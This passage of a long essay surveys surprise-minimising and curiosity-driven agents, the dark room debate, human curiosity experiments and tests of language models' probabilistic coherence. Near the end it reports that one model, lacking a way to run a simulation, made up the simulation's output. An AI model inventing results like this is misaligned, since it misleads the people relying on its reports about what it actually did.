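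*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as several related concerns rather than a single argument. One is why a surprise minimiser would leave the room to eat. Another, which may need a separate answer, is why it would leave to seek novelty, as people do when they ride rollercoasters.

### What the creature expects

Friston rejects the second premise. Dark rooms have low entropy because little varies in them, but surprise depends on what a creature expects, and people do not expect to live in the dark. For example, when the lizard is in a burrow where it always feels cold, its sensations have an entropy of 0, but each has a surprisal of 2.06 bits under the lizard's model. On a sunny rock, where it feels warm 90% of the time, the entropy is higher, at 0.47 bits, but the average surprisal is only 0.56 bits. Friston adds that some animals have evolved to live in caves, and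 a dark room would not surprise them.

This works only if the lizard's expectations don't change. A lizard that learned from its time in the burrow would come to expect cold, and its surprisal would fall towards 0. The reply therefore needs expectations that evidence cannot revise, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". Sun and Firestone draw on Klein to argue that people do revise such expectations. Someone who is on a religious fast or a hunger strike, or who learns that the water is unsafe, stops expecting to drink. One could add exceptions for these cases, but the prediction would then describe what people do without explaining it.

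Thornton raises a similar worry in the dialogue. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see it more sharply. Another finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern fits its model, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. The instruction to minimise surprise rules out almost no behaviour until someone specifies the probabilities.

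Friston replies that evolution selects the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. He accepts that this involves a tautology, and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit survive and survivors count as fit. Clark is not fully satisfied, because many species share a woodland and it is unclear what would make one of them the optimal inhabitant.

Sun and Firestone compare the reply to one by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this could explain anything. "We leave dark rooms because we predict that we will" seems to have the same fault. Either people make no such prediction, or the theorist can invent one for every action.

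Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, respond that the predictions are not arbitrary. Creatures are born with confident, optimistic predictions about things like their blood sugar, and act to make them come true. How firmly a creature holds a prediction determines whether it acts to fulfil the prediction or revises it. A hunger striker temporarily holds a political expectation more firmly than a bodily one. A child who expects to be a star at mathematics but does badly may give up the expectation, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief. They argue that once we specify a creature's body, environment and initial expectations, the theory makes testable predictions about everything else.

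Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily expectation comes true. People would still want to leave. If the optimistic predictions also include seeing friends and going on hikes, it is hard to say what makes them optimistic except that people want these things. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which is sympathetic to Friston's theory, also argues that the word is unhelpful, because a creature suited to the dark would stay there out of the same "optimism".

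The reply shows that an agent that minimises surprise need not sit in a dark room, but most of its explanation comes from the list of expectations. Testing the theory would require a way to find out what a creature expects without first watching what it does.

### Surprise over the long run

Another reply is that a creature may accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that to minimise surprise over a long period, a creature has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room to explore.

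Sun and Firestone ask whether the period over which an agent minimises surprise is a day, a lifetime, or the history of the species. They also mention people who reread a favourite poem though it teaches them little, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip despite having no long run to plan for. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail, but say the principle is a framework for producing testable models, not itself a hypothesis.

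Clark (2018), in *A nice surprise?*, accepts that simple information-theoretic aims are not enough to explain the pursuit of novelty. He adds the built-in structure of each species, active searching for information, and cultural practices. His account is more believable than one based on surprise alone, but it loses much of the simplicity that made the principle of minimising surprise attractive. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, objects that a theory with no desires, drives or reward signals has too few tools to explain motivation. He also points out that an answer that is right in the long run comes too late when a lion is approaching.

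### Expected free energy

*Curious Inferences* relies on a formula for plans, called expected free energy, which adds something to the free energy of a single observation. Theorists who use it call their approach active inference. In a simple form,

expected free energy = expected surprisal of the outcome, measured by the agent's preferences − expected information gain.

The first part, the pragmatic term, represents the agent's preferences as probabilities. Outcomes the agent wants have high probabilities, so unwanted outcomes have high surprisal. The second part, the epistemic term, uses the same expected information gain as the earlier coin examples. The agent picks the plan with the lowest total.

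Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, simulated an agent, such as a rat in a maze, that chooses between a safe arm with a small reward and a risky arm with a large reward or none. In a version with invented numbers, the rat's preferences give a probability of 0.6 to a large reward, 0.3 to a small one and 0.1 to nothing, so the surprisals are 0.74, 1.74 and 3.32 bits. The rat thinks the risky arm is equally likely to be one that pays out 90% of the time or one that pays out 10% of the time.

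| | Pragmatic term | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 1.74 bits | 0 | 1.74 bits |
| Risky arm, odds unknown | 2.03 bits | 0.53 bits | 1.50 bits |
| Risky arm, known to pay half the time | 2.03 bits | 0 | 2.03 bits |

The rat tries the risky arm when it does not know the odds, and avoids it when it knows they are even. If its first try brings a large reward, the expected free energy of the risky arm falls to 0.99 bits and the rat returns to it. If it finds nothing, the expected free energy rises to 2.65 bits and the rat switches to the safe arm. In the simulations by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, the agent likewise favoured the risky option at first because it could learn something there.

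Seth and colleagues maintain that the information term follows from minimising surprise. A rat that cared only about the pragmatic term would choose the safe arm if it had one choice left. With three choices left, it would do better to start with the risky arm, because what it learned would improve its later choices. Its total surprise would average 4.94 bits, against 5.21 if it always chose the safe arm. To this extent Seth and colleagues are right, for the same reason that Good's theorem holds.

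But under the full formula, the rat also chooses the risky arm on the last choice of its life, when the information can no longer prevent any surprise. The formula therefore gives learning value for its own sake. This may better describe curious creatures, including the patient who takes the trip, but it goes beyond minimising surprise.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) uses an earlier version of the theory, in which the value of a plan is its expected utility plus the entropy of its outcomes. This rewards varied outcomes instead of information. With the rat's numbers, the risky arm would get a bonus of 1 bit and score 1.03 bits whether or not the rat knew the odds. Even a rat that knew the odds would therefore keep gambling, like the agent that chose coin tosses by their expected surprisal. Both versions count as ways to minimise surprise, but they lead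 to opposite choices when the odds are known.

### A failed prediction or a frustrated preference

In these models, "surprise" can mean that an outcome is improbable under the agent's forecast or that it is improbable under its preferences. The rat's forecast gives a probability of 0.5 to finding nothing in the risky arm on its first try, while its preferences give that outcome 0.1. Finding nothing therefore has a surprisal of 1 bit under the forecast and 3.32 bits under the preferences.

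*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* draws a similar distinction. An agent without preferences minimises free energy by fitting its beliefs to the world, while an agent with preferences also tries to get the observations it prefers. Only fitting beliefs to the world bears on epistemic value. If the rat finds no food in the maze, it should change its forecast, but it has no reason to stop wanting food.

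Van de Cruys and colleagues deny that goals and beliefs are essentially different. They accept that optimistic prediction is not rational in the classical sense, and suggest that it trades some accuracy for motivation. For example, if the rat used its preferences as its forecast for the risky arm, its expected surprisal would be 2.03 bits, about twice the 1 bit from an honest forecast.

Merging belief and desire also makes some ordinary behaviour hard to explain. Sun and Firestone describe someone who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out, and so brings less cash and asks friends to watch them. If people acted to fulfil their predictions, this person would drink more. The case is easy to describe with two sets of probabilities, one for the person's forecast, where heavy drinking is probable, and one for their preferences, where it is improbable. But this brings back the distinction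 between belief and desire in different words.

An exchange on LessWrong centred on the same distinction. Worley proposed that human values are based on minimising prediction error. He pictured the brain as layers of simple control systems that, like thermostats, compare an input with a set point and signal the difference. Some of these set points hardly change, which is why people do not end up in dark rooms.

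One critic replied that predicting something and wanting it have different consequences. A person who predicts sunshine plans a picnic for sunny weather, while one who merely wants sunshine also prepares for rain. The critic added that familiar behaviour is weak evidence of a preference for predictability, because any agent that has learned its environment well repeats what works. Someone may eat the same few meals, for example, because they like the food.

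The critic also argued that engineers often find it useful to reward learning agents for reaching unpredictable states, and that evolution may have done something similar. Worley suggested that one control system might expect a certain amount of error and cause restlessness when there is too little. The critic thought the rest of the brain would outweigh it, since every other part would act to avoid error. In the critic's view, people enjoy making progress in understanding, so they dislike television static, tire of patterns they have mastered, and love music that sets up expectations and then breaks them.

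Worley later said he meant control systems in general, not only those that predict. This view is more defensible, but it removes the special role of surprise, because a control system can be away from its target without any error in prediction, as when a thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C.

### SMiRL

The dark room objection fits best an agent that has no built-in expectations and learns what is normal only from its own experience. Glen Berseth and colleagues built such an agent in *SMiRL* (2019), whose name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. SMiRL uses an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself apart from success at a task:

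reward for a state = log (probability of the state, estimated from the states seen so far) = −surprisal.

The agent keeps a running estimate of how common each kind of state has been since the start of the episode, and learns to reach states that are probable under that estimate. In the block-stacking game Tetris, for example, it can record how often each cell of the board has been full. If a cell has been full 5% of the time, the agent's surprise is 0.07 bits when the cell is empty and 4.32 bits when it is full. Blocks keep falling, so the agent has to clear rows to keep the board familiar.

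Berseth and colleagues reported that their agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, and kept a simulated human body from falling over, without any reward for those tasks. In each of these environments, things go wrong whether or not the agent acts, and the agent keeps its surroundings familiar by staying safe.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, also tested the same reward in quieter environments. In Tetris, the surprise minimiser learned better than an agent trained on the game's own reward. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, it caught them because that stopped them moving. But in a maze where nothing moved, it stood still and did not look for the goal. It also scored zero in the Atari game Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road. Hugessen and colleagues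 then built an agent that switches between avoiding and seeking surprise.

These results support both sides of the dark room debate. A surprise minimiser without suitable expectations stays put when its environment allows it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) points out that Friston's answer relies on expectations that are part of a creature's nature, and that a reward like SMiRL's lacks such expectations.

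Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, in *Information is Power* (2021), tried to solve the problem without giving the agent preferences. Their test world has an empty room and a busy one, where two particles move until the agent stops them by tagging them. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings. An agent that minimised the surprisal of what it saw often hid in the empty room. Another, rewarded for information about the particles, found and watched them but did not stop them.

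The new agent, called IC2, tracks its beliefs about the whole world, including the parts out of view, and tries to keep them certain and unchanging. Hiding no longer helps, because the agent then becomes unsure where the particles are. Instead, it learned to find and stop them. Rhinehart and colleagues also trained a separate exploring policy that seeks out places where the agent's model is poor. Without it, the agent might never learn that the particles existed, and so would have no reason to look for them.

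IC2 also shows that an agent can improve its beliefs by simplifying the world rather than learning more about it. Once the particles stop, the agent knows where they are but has learned nothing more about how they move. That may be ideal for someone who wants to control a machine, but it leaves someone who wants to understand the particles with no motion to study.

Researchers have also added SMiRL's reward to agents that already have a task. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) used it in a simulation of energy pricing. It worked best with a weight of about 0.12 alongside the main reward. Energy use became steadier than with the main reward alone.

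The approach did less well in *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares artificial agents with real mice avoiding a predator. Mice often wait and gather information before they enter a new area. Adding SMiRL to a modern learning agent did not produce this waiting, which the paper attributes to penalising surprise at every step. A mouse has more reason to fear a predator than an unfamiliar wall, but a reward based only on familiarity does not reflect that difference.

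## Agents rewarded for surprise

Researchers have also built agents with the opposite reward to SMiRL's, which learn to seek surprise instead of avoiding it. They usually call these agents curious, by analogy with animals. Rats that have gone a day without food will explore fresh bedding in their cage before they eat, and rhesus monkeys will give up some juice to learn the result of a gamble, even when they can't use the information. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether curious creatures seek surprise, information or knowledge. The difference matters for artificial agents because rewarding one rather than another can lead to very different behaviour.

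### What curiosity aims at

In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake. Creatures learn mainly by correcting failed predictions, so they are usually gaining knowledge when they are surprised. On this account, surprise is the reward that drives curiosity, and the purpose of curiosity is to gain knowledge. Nagel compares this with thirst. Forebrain neurons respond to changes in ion concentration, but the purpose of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated. Either signal can fail to serve its purpose, since some diseases disrupt thirst and a surprising illusion can lead someone to a false belief.

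Peter Carruthers doubts that a bee could desire knowledge, because it has no concept of knowledge. *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (Carruthers 2023) argues that animals can be curious without any conception of minds. As Nagel describes this view, a lost bee's curiosity is directed at a question, such as where the hive is, and ends when the bee acquires a belief that answers it. Nagel replies that an animal can feel surprise without a concept of knowledge, and that a false belief would also answer the question, so it is unclear why curiosity of Carruthers's kind would help the bee. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a surprise that leads to a false belief is also rewarding on Nagel's account. Both accounts therefore rely on investigation usually leading to the truth.

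Other researchers describe curiosity as a desire for information. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, suggest that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, whatever the consequences. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue instead that curiosity aims at useful knowledge. In their model, an agent will meet various things again and benefit if it responds to them correctly:

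value of knowledge = the sum, over all things, of p × c.

Here p is the probability of meeting a thing again and c is the agent's confidence that it would respond correctly. Curiosity about a thing is how quickly this value would rise with more exposure to it:

curiosity = learning rate × p × (1 − c).

If an agent is equally likely to meet everything again, and everything is equally easy to learn, it should be most curious about what it knows least. If it is more likely to meet familiar things, it should be most curious about things it partly knows. When the chance of meeting something again is proportional to past exposure, curiosity peaks at a confidence of about 0.63. For example, someone living in San Francisco is probably more curious about its weather than about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, but that would probably change if they got a job in Kakamega.

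### Shock pens, trivia questions and infants

Hsee and Ruan left students alone with pens supposedly left over from another experiment. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that 27 students knew which pens would give an electric shock, while another 27 knew only that some would. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, the students who did not know clicked about five pens on average. Those who knew clicked about three, two of which gave shocks.

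Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* points out a mundane explanation for this result. Someone who just wants to try one pen of each kind will need more clicks if the pens are unmarked. Hsee and Ruan therefore ran a second study in which each participant had ten pens that would give a shock, ten that would not, and ten that might. On average, participants clicked 4.16 of the uncertain pens, 1.69 of the harmless ones and 1.03 of those that always gave shocks.

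In a third study, participants could click 48 buttons, which each played the sound of either running water or nails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most of the buttons were unlabelled and about 28 when most had labels, and those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In an online study with hidden pictures of unpleasant insects, people clicked less and felt happier if they first had to predict how they would feel.

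The pen results show that people will accept pain to resolve a trivial uncertainty, but they don't show whether people want surprise or information. If half of the uncertain pens are live, clicking one has an expected surprisal of 1 bit and gives 1 bit of information about the pen. A coin toss also has a surprisal of 1 bit, yet people don't feel a constant urge to toss coins. Nagel suggests that the pen is different because it is a lasting object. Once someone has classified it as live or dead, they have new expectations that later events could violate. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on what the person learns about the pen, so it supports the view that people seek knowledge more than it supports the view that they seek surprise.

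Kang and colleagues found in 2009 that people are usually most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer. Dubey and Griffiths tested whether they could move this peak. They asked 303 people online to rate their confidence and curiosity about 40 of the same questions, and found the usual peak. Participants could then see any answer by waiting ten seconds. Afterwards, they took a test on ten of the questions and earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

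Half of the participants knew that the test would favour questions they were confident about, and they most often chose to see the answers to questions they were moderately confident about. The rest knew that the test would pick questions at random, and they most often chose the questions they were least confident about. In a second experiment, 209 people practised three games in which they guessed sequences of one, three or six keys. They spent most of their practice on the medium game, but those who had already played more, or who knew that the paid round would probably use the hardest game, practised the hardest game most.

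These results fit the model well, but they may reflect how people prepare for a paid test more than they reflect curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately count such preparation as curiosity too. The shock pens are harder for them to explain, since knowing which pen is live has no obvious use. They could reply that curiosity evolved because knowledge is usually useful, and that it still operates when knowledge is not.

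Infants also pay the most attention to moderately predictable events. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin found in 2012 that infants tended to look away from events that were either very predictable or very unpredictable, given what they had already seen. If infants simply sought surprise, they should have looked longest at the least predictable events. Perez and Feigenson found that infants did not explore after a surprising event if the researchers immediately explained it, so surprise alone was apparently not enough to make them curious.

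### Expected learning and surprise

Surprise and the prospect of learning usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which makes people curious. *Quantifying Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, 2020) describes a task that partly separates them. Participants watched miners dig 50 times in one of two mines and find either gold or rocks. On about 30% of the digs, a bandit had stolen any gold and left only rocks. After each dig, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

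A Bayesian model calculated how surprising each result was and how much the answer would teach someone about the bandit and about the mine. The table shows how much of the variation in curiosity each measure explained in two experiments, with 101 and 99 adults.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the result | 0.1% | 5% (more surprise, less curiosity) |
| Surprise at the result, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
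| Expected learning about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Expected learning about the mine | 31% | 22% |
| Both kinds of expected learning | 32.5% | 30% |
| All measures together | 33% | 31% |

Once the model included expected learning, surprise added very little. The measure of surprise was the gap between the expected and actual reward. In this task, that gap always rises and falls with surprisal if the expected reward takes the bandit into account.

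This is strong evidence against the view that curiosity is mainly a reaction to a past surprise. It is weaker evidence against Nagel, who holds that creatures seek surprises they have not yet had. The answer about the bandit would settle that question completely, so its expected information equals its expected surprisal. Expected learning about the mine is a better test because it differs from the surprise of the answer. It still predicted curiosity when the other measures were held constant, which suggests that people want more than to be surprised.

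In *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity* (2021), Liquin and colleagues repeated the test with 55 children aged five to nine and 55 adults. Participants chose between two candy machines while a squirrel sometimes added or stole candy, and they showed curiosity by choosing a picture of a raised hand. Expected learning best predicted curiosity in both groups, but the link was about twice as strong in adults. At a given level of uncertainty and expected learning, children were less curious after surprising results. Liquin and colleagues suggest that children may like to confirm what they already believe, though this pattern could be specific to the task.

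### Rewarding failed predictions

Curiosity is most useful to an artificial agent when other rewards are rare. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the results of its games alone, because every game soon ends in a win, a loss or a draw. But in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to explore a maze of 99 rooms, and an agent that acts at random reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. An average human scores about 4,700 points. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, trained only on the game's score and never scored a point, while agents with a reward for curiosity did much better.

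Jürgen Schmidhuber was already publishing designs for curious agents in 1991. In the simplest kind, the agent learns to predict what will happen and gets an intrinsic reward when it is wrong:

reward = squared distance between the prediction and what happened.

An agent can be rewarded for its prediction error or, if it predicts probabilities, for the surprisal of what happened. Either way, the agent goes where its predictions fail. As it learns to predict a place, the reward there fades and the agent moves on. This method fails when the agent finds something it can never learn to predict. Schmidhuber gave the example of a television showing white noise. Every picture is new and unpredictable, so an agent that seeks prediction errors can watch it forever. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem.

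A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each makes a screen show one of four pictures. The first screen always shows a circle, while the second picks a picture at random. The agent can use a rule from Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, to estimate the probabilities:

probability of a picture = (times it has appeared + 1/4) / (number of presses + 1).

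Before the first press, the agent gives each picture a probability of 1/4, so whatever appears has a surprisal of 2 bits, and the agent cannot tell the screens apart. After 100 presses of each button, it gives the circle on the first screen a probability of 0.993, so another circle has a surprisal of only 0.01 bits. If each picture on the random screen has appeared 25 times, the next one still has a surprisal of 2 bits. Over 1,000 presses of each button, the agent earns about 9 bits of reward from the first screen and about 2,000 from the random one.

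Nagel says television static is unsurprising because nobody has any expectation about its next arrangement of dots. This resembles Harker's view that surprises are contrary to expectation, and it may be true of how static feels. But Nagel also calls coin flips mildly surprising, although people have no particular expectation about those either. If lack of expectation makes static unsurprising, it should make coin flips unsurprising too. It seems simpler to say that static is surprising in one sense but there is nothing to learn from it.

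### Learned features, learning progress and information gain

One way to repair the reward is to change what the agent predicts. Deepak Pathak and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an agent predicting every pixel would be endlessly curious about leaves moving in the wind. They trained a network to look at two successive situations and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network has no reason to keep track of the leaves, because the leaves don't help with this task. The agent then predicts only the features that the network has kept:

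reward = squared distance between the predicted features and the actual features.

In three-dimensional mazes, these agents explored better than agents trained only on the game's reward, and they did not get stuck watching static. But the method fails if the agent controls the noise. In the example, a new picture shows that the agent has pressed the second button, so the network may keep the picture as a useful feature. Nagel notes that such agents can still get stuck flipping coins or changing channels on a television that switches at random.

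Another repair is to reward improvement instead of error. Schmidhuber proposed this too in 1991, as *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) recounts. The reward, called learning progress, is

reward = log₂ (probability of what happened under the new model) − log₂ (its probability under the old model).

A third option rewards information gain, measured by the Bayesian surprise of each observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* treats this as the theoretically best reward for curiosity and looks for prediction-based rewards that approximate it with less computation. The table applies all three options to the example. It calculates Bayesian surprise using the standard prior that leads to the rule for estimating probabilities.

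| | Surprisal | Learning progress | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press of either button | 2 bits | 1.32 bits | 1.06 bits |
| Press 101, always a circle | 0.01 bits | 0.0001 bits | 0.00005 bits |
| Press 101, random picture | 2 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.02 bits |

Learning progress and Bayesian surprise both fade on the random screen, so the agent eventually loses interest. They fade more slowly than on the first screen, partly because the agent still has to learn that all four pictures are equally common. Learning progress also gives the agent some reward even when it has learned nothing, because the new model is tested on the same picture it was just adjusted to fit.

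Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan warned in 2007 that an agent has to measure its learning progress by comparing its old and new models in the same situation. If a robot simply compared its recent errors with its earlier ones, turning from a leaf in the wind to a white wall would suddenly make its predictions far better and earn it a large reward, even though it had learned nothing.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do this with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is

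reward = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version.

The agent calculates this on an observation it has not yet trained on, so it isn't rewarded for fitting noise it has already seen. On a random screen the two errors should be about equal, and the reward should average about zero. Hou and colleagues tested the method with handwritten digits, a three-dimensional maze and Atari games, all with added noise. They report that its reward settled faster than those of rival methods, and that their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher on Atari.

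They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed positive multiple of it. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem does not show this, because it only sets a minimum reward for each amount of information. A less informative observation could still earn a larger reward.

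Other methods estimate how much of the error is noise. One subtracts the agent's estimate of the noise from its prediction error. Another, which takes more computation, trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. On the random screen, the models' predictions should converge on all the pictures being equally likely, even though each model keeps failing to predict the next one.

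Even a good measure of information gain is not the best reward for every purpose. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six different rewards in many artificial environments. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering every place and for building an accurate model. But a novelty reward, which is higher for rarely visited places, was best for visiting all places evenly. Visiting evenly can matter if the world may change, because an agent rewarded only for information gain has no reason to return to a place once it has learned everything about it. A combination of the two rewards came close to the best result on every measure, including collecting ordinary rewards.

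### Choosing whether to seek or avoid surprise

Agents that seek surprise and agents that avoid it do well in different environments. In experiments by Hugessen and colleagues, a surprise-seeking agent found the goal in a static maze, while an agent trained with SMiRL's reward to avoid surprise stood still. Among randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-seeking agent avoided catching any, because free butterflies kept the scene varied. A third agent chose between SMiRL's reward and its opposite, the surprisal of each state given the states seen so far.

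The agent makes this choice at the start of each episode. Afterwards it measures how much it changed the entropy of what it saw, compared with an agent that acts at random:

score = |entropy for the agent − entropy for random actions| / entropy for random actions.

Suppose random actions produce an entropy of 10 bits. Seeking surprise scores 0.5 if it raises the entropy to 15 bits, and avoiding surprise scores 0.1 if it lowers the entropy only to 9 bits. The agent mostly picks the option with the better average score, but adds a bonus for the one it has tried less often. The idea is that an agent that makes a large difference to its surroundings must have some control over them.

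| Environment | What the agent settled on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still maze | Seeking surprise | Consistently found the goal |
| Tetris | Avoiding surprise | Consistently survived for the full 200 steps |
| Butterflies, large map | Avoiding surprise | Caught more than half of them |
| Butterflies, small map | Seeking surprise | Learned to avoid them |

The small map shows the weakness of this rule. Even an agent that moves at random catches most of the butterflies there, so an agent following the rule could make at least as large a difference by avoiding them as by catching them. The agent also avoided butterflies on large maps crowded with them. The score measures how much the agent changes its surroundings, not whether the change is worthwhile.

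Hugessen and colleagues also tested their agent on simplified versions of five Atari games. In *Freeway* and *Breakout*, it did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, an agent trained on the score produced about as much entropy as one acting at random, so controlling entropy did little to help an agent play well. In the full version of *Freeway*, their agent solved the game more often than one that only sought surprise, but an agent trained on the score did best.

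The rule also doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem. An agent that stays in front of a random screen could end up with much higher entropy than one that wanders past it, so the rule could reward staying.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* proposes to replace the choice with a single reward, in an agent called PRIME. It objects that switching between rewards changes the agent's goal while the agent is still learning how to pursue it. PRIME's target is

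reward = expected information gain − λ × expected surprisal that would remain for someone who knew the probabilities.

The number λ sets how strongly the agent avoids noise. If λ is 0.5, the first press of either button in the earlier example is worth 0.59 bits. After 100 presses, another press is worth about −0.02 bits for the button that always shows a circle and about −0.97 bits for the random one. The agent therefore explores until it has nothing left to learn, then prefers predictable places.

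Calculating this exactly is too hard in large environments, so PRIME uses approximations. The first version used the disagreement between several networks to estimate information gain, but the networks became so similar that the signal almost vanished. The working version instead gives a bonus that shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same situation. It also drops the penalty for noise when the agent expects to learn something soon afterwards, so a noisy corridor does not stop the agent from reaching an unexplored room. The experiments use small versions of the maze and butterfly environments, and a detailed comparison with other agents is left for later work.

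Only the first part of PRIME's reward encourages learning. Once an agent knows that a screen is random, avoiding the screen does not make its beliefs more accurate. The penalty may still be useful, because predictable surroundings are easier to control, but it is a preference for predictability that the designers added to the agent's curiosity.

Another option is to change the environment instead of the reward. Nagel suggests that animals may avoid the traps partly because they rarely have an easy way to produce random events, though he concedes that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels. Animals also have to eat, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, proposes experiments in which resources are limited, so that agents cannot keep up habits that would otherwise be stable. An agent that had to find food could not watch a random screen continuously,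 but it might return to the screen each time it had eaten.

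## Language models rewarded for consistency

A language model is a network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers, so someone or something has to judge the answers. When no reliable judge is available, some researchers reward the model when its answers agree with and support one another. Others have tested how coherent models are without such a reward.

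### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful. It also assigns the source's latest report a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. By the laws of probability, the report's overall probability of being true must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model gives 0.85 when asked about the report directly, its answers are incoherent.

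Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this kind of test on seven recent models. Each model read records, such as a source's past reports or a log of mechanical faults, and gave each probability in a separate conversation, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For example, the gap between 0.85 and 0.78 is 0.47 in log-odds. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see how much of the incoherence persisted across them.

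| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large discrepancies, so it can exceed the average gap. For Opus, Grok and GLM, it could be zero. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's incoherence remained however Potash phrased the question.

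Incoherence was a useful warning of error, since in every model answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). This is partly inevitable, because two answers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the gap did not reliably show which answer to trust. When Gemini was incoherent, the calculated answer was usually better, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer was better on average. Coherent answers could also be wrong. When GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was at most 0.1, its direct answer was still off by 0.25 on average.

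Whether a model counts as coherent also depends on whether its separate conversations belong to a single believer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of future events and checked whether a bookmaker could use the answers to construct bets that guaranteed the model a loss. A model fails this test if, for example, it gives a film a higher probability of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. When the models answered in separate conversations, they failed in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30. The models could follow the rules when they had access to their earlier answers, but they had no lasting set of credences to keep their answers consistent across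 conversations.

A model may also contain more coherent information than appears in its output. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports that imposing the laws of probability on models' internal representations yielded coherent and more accurate probabilities. This is one reason to hope that coherence could help extract what a model has already learned.

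### Do they change as the evidence requires?

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update their beliefs correctly. In one test, they gave a model a description of an invented world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They also gave it the prior and the probability of each result for each class, so conditionalization determined the correct posterior. In another test, the model played Twenty Questions about animals, and the researchers compared its beliefs with those implied by its own probabilities for each answer.

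Models that had to answer at once ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. When they could reason first, their answers to the simpler protein problems were almost exact. On harder problems with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up its output. It came close to the correct posterior once it could run code.

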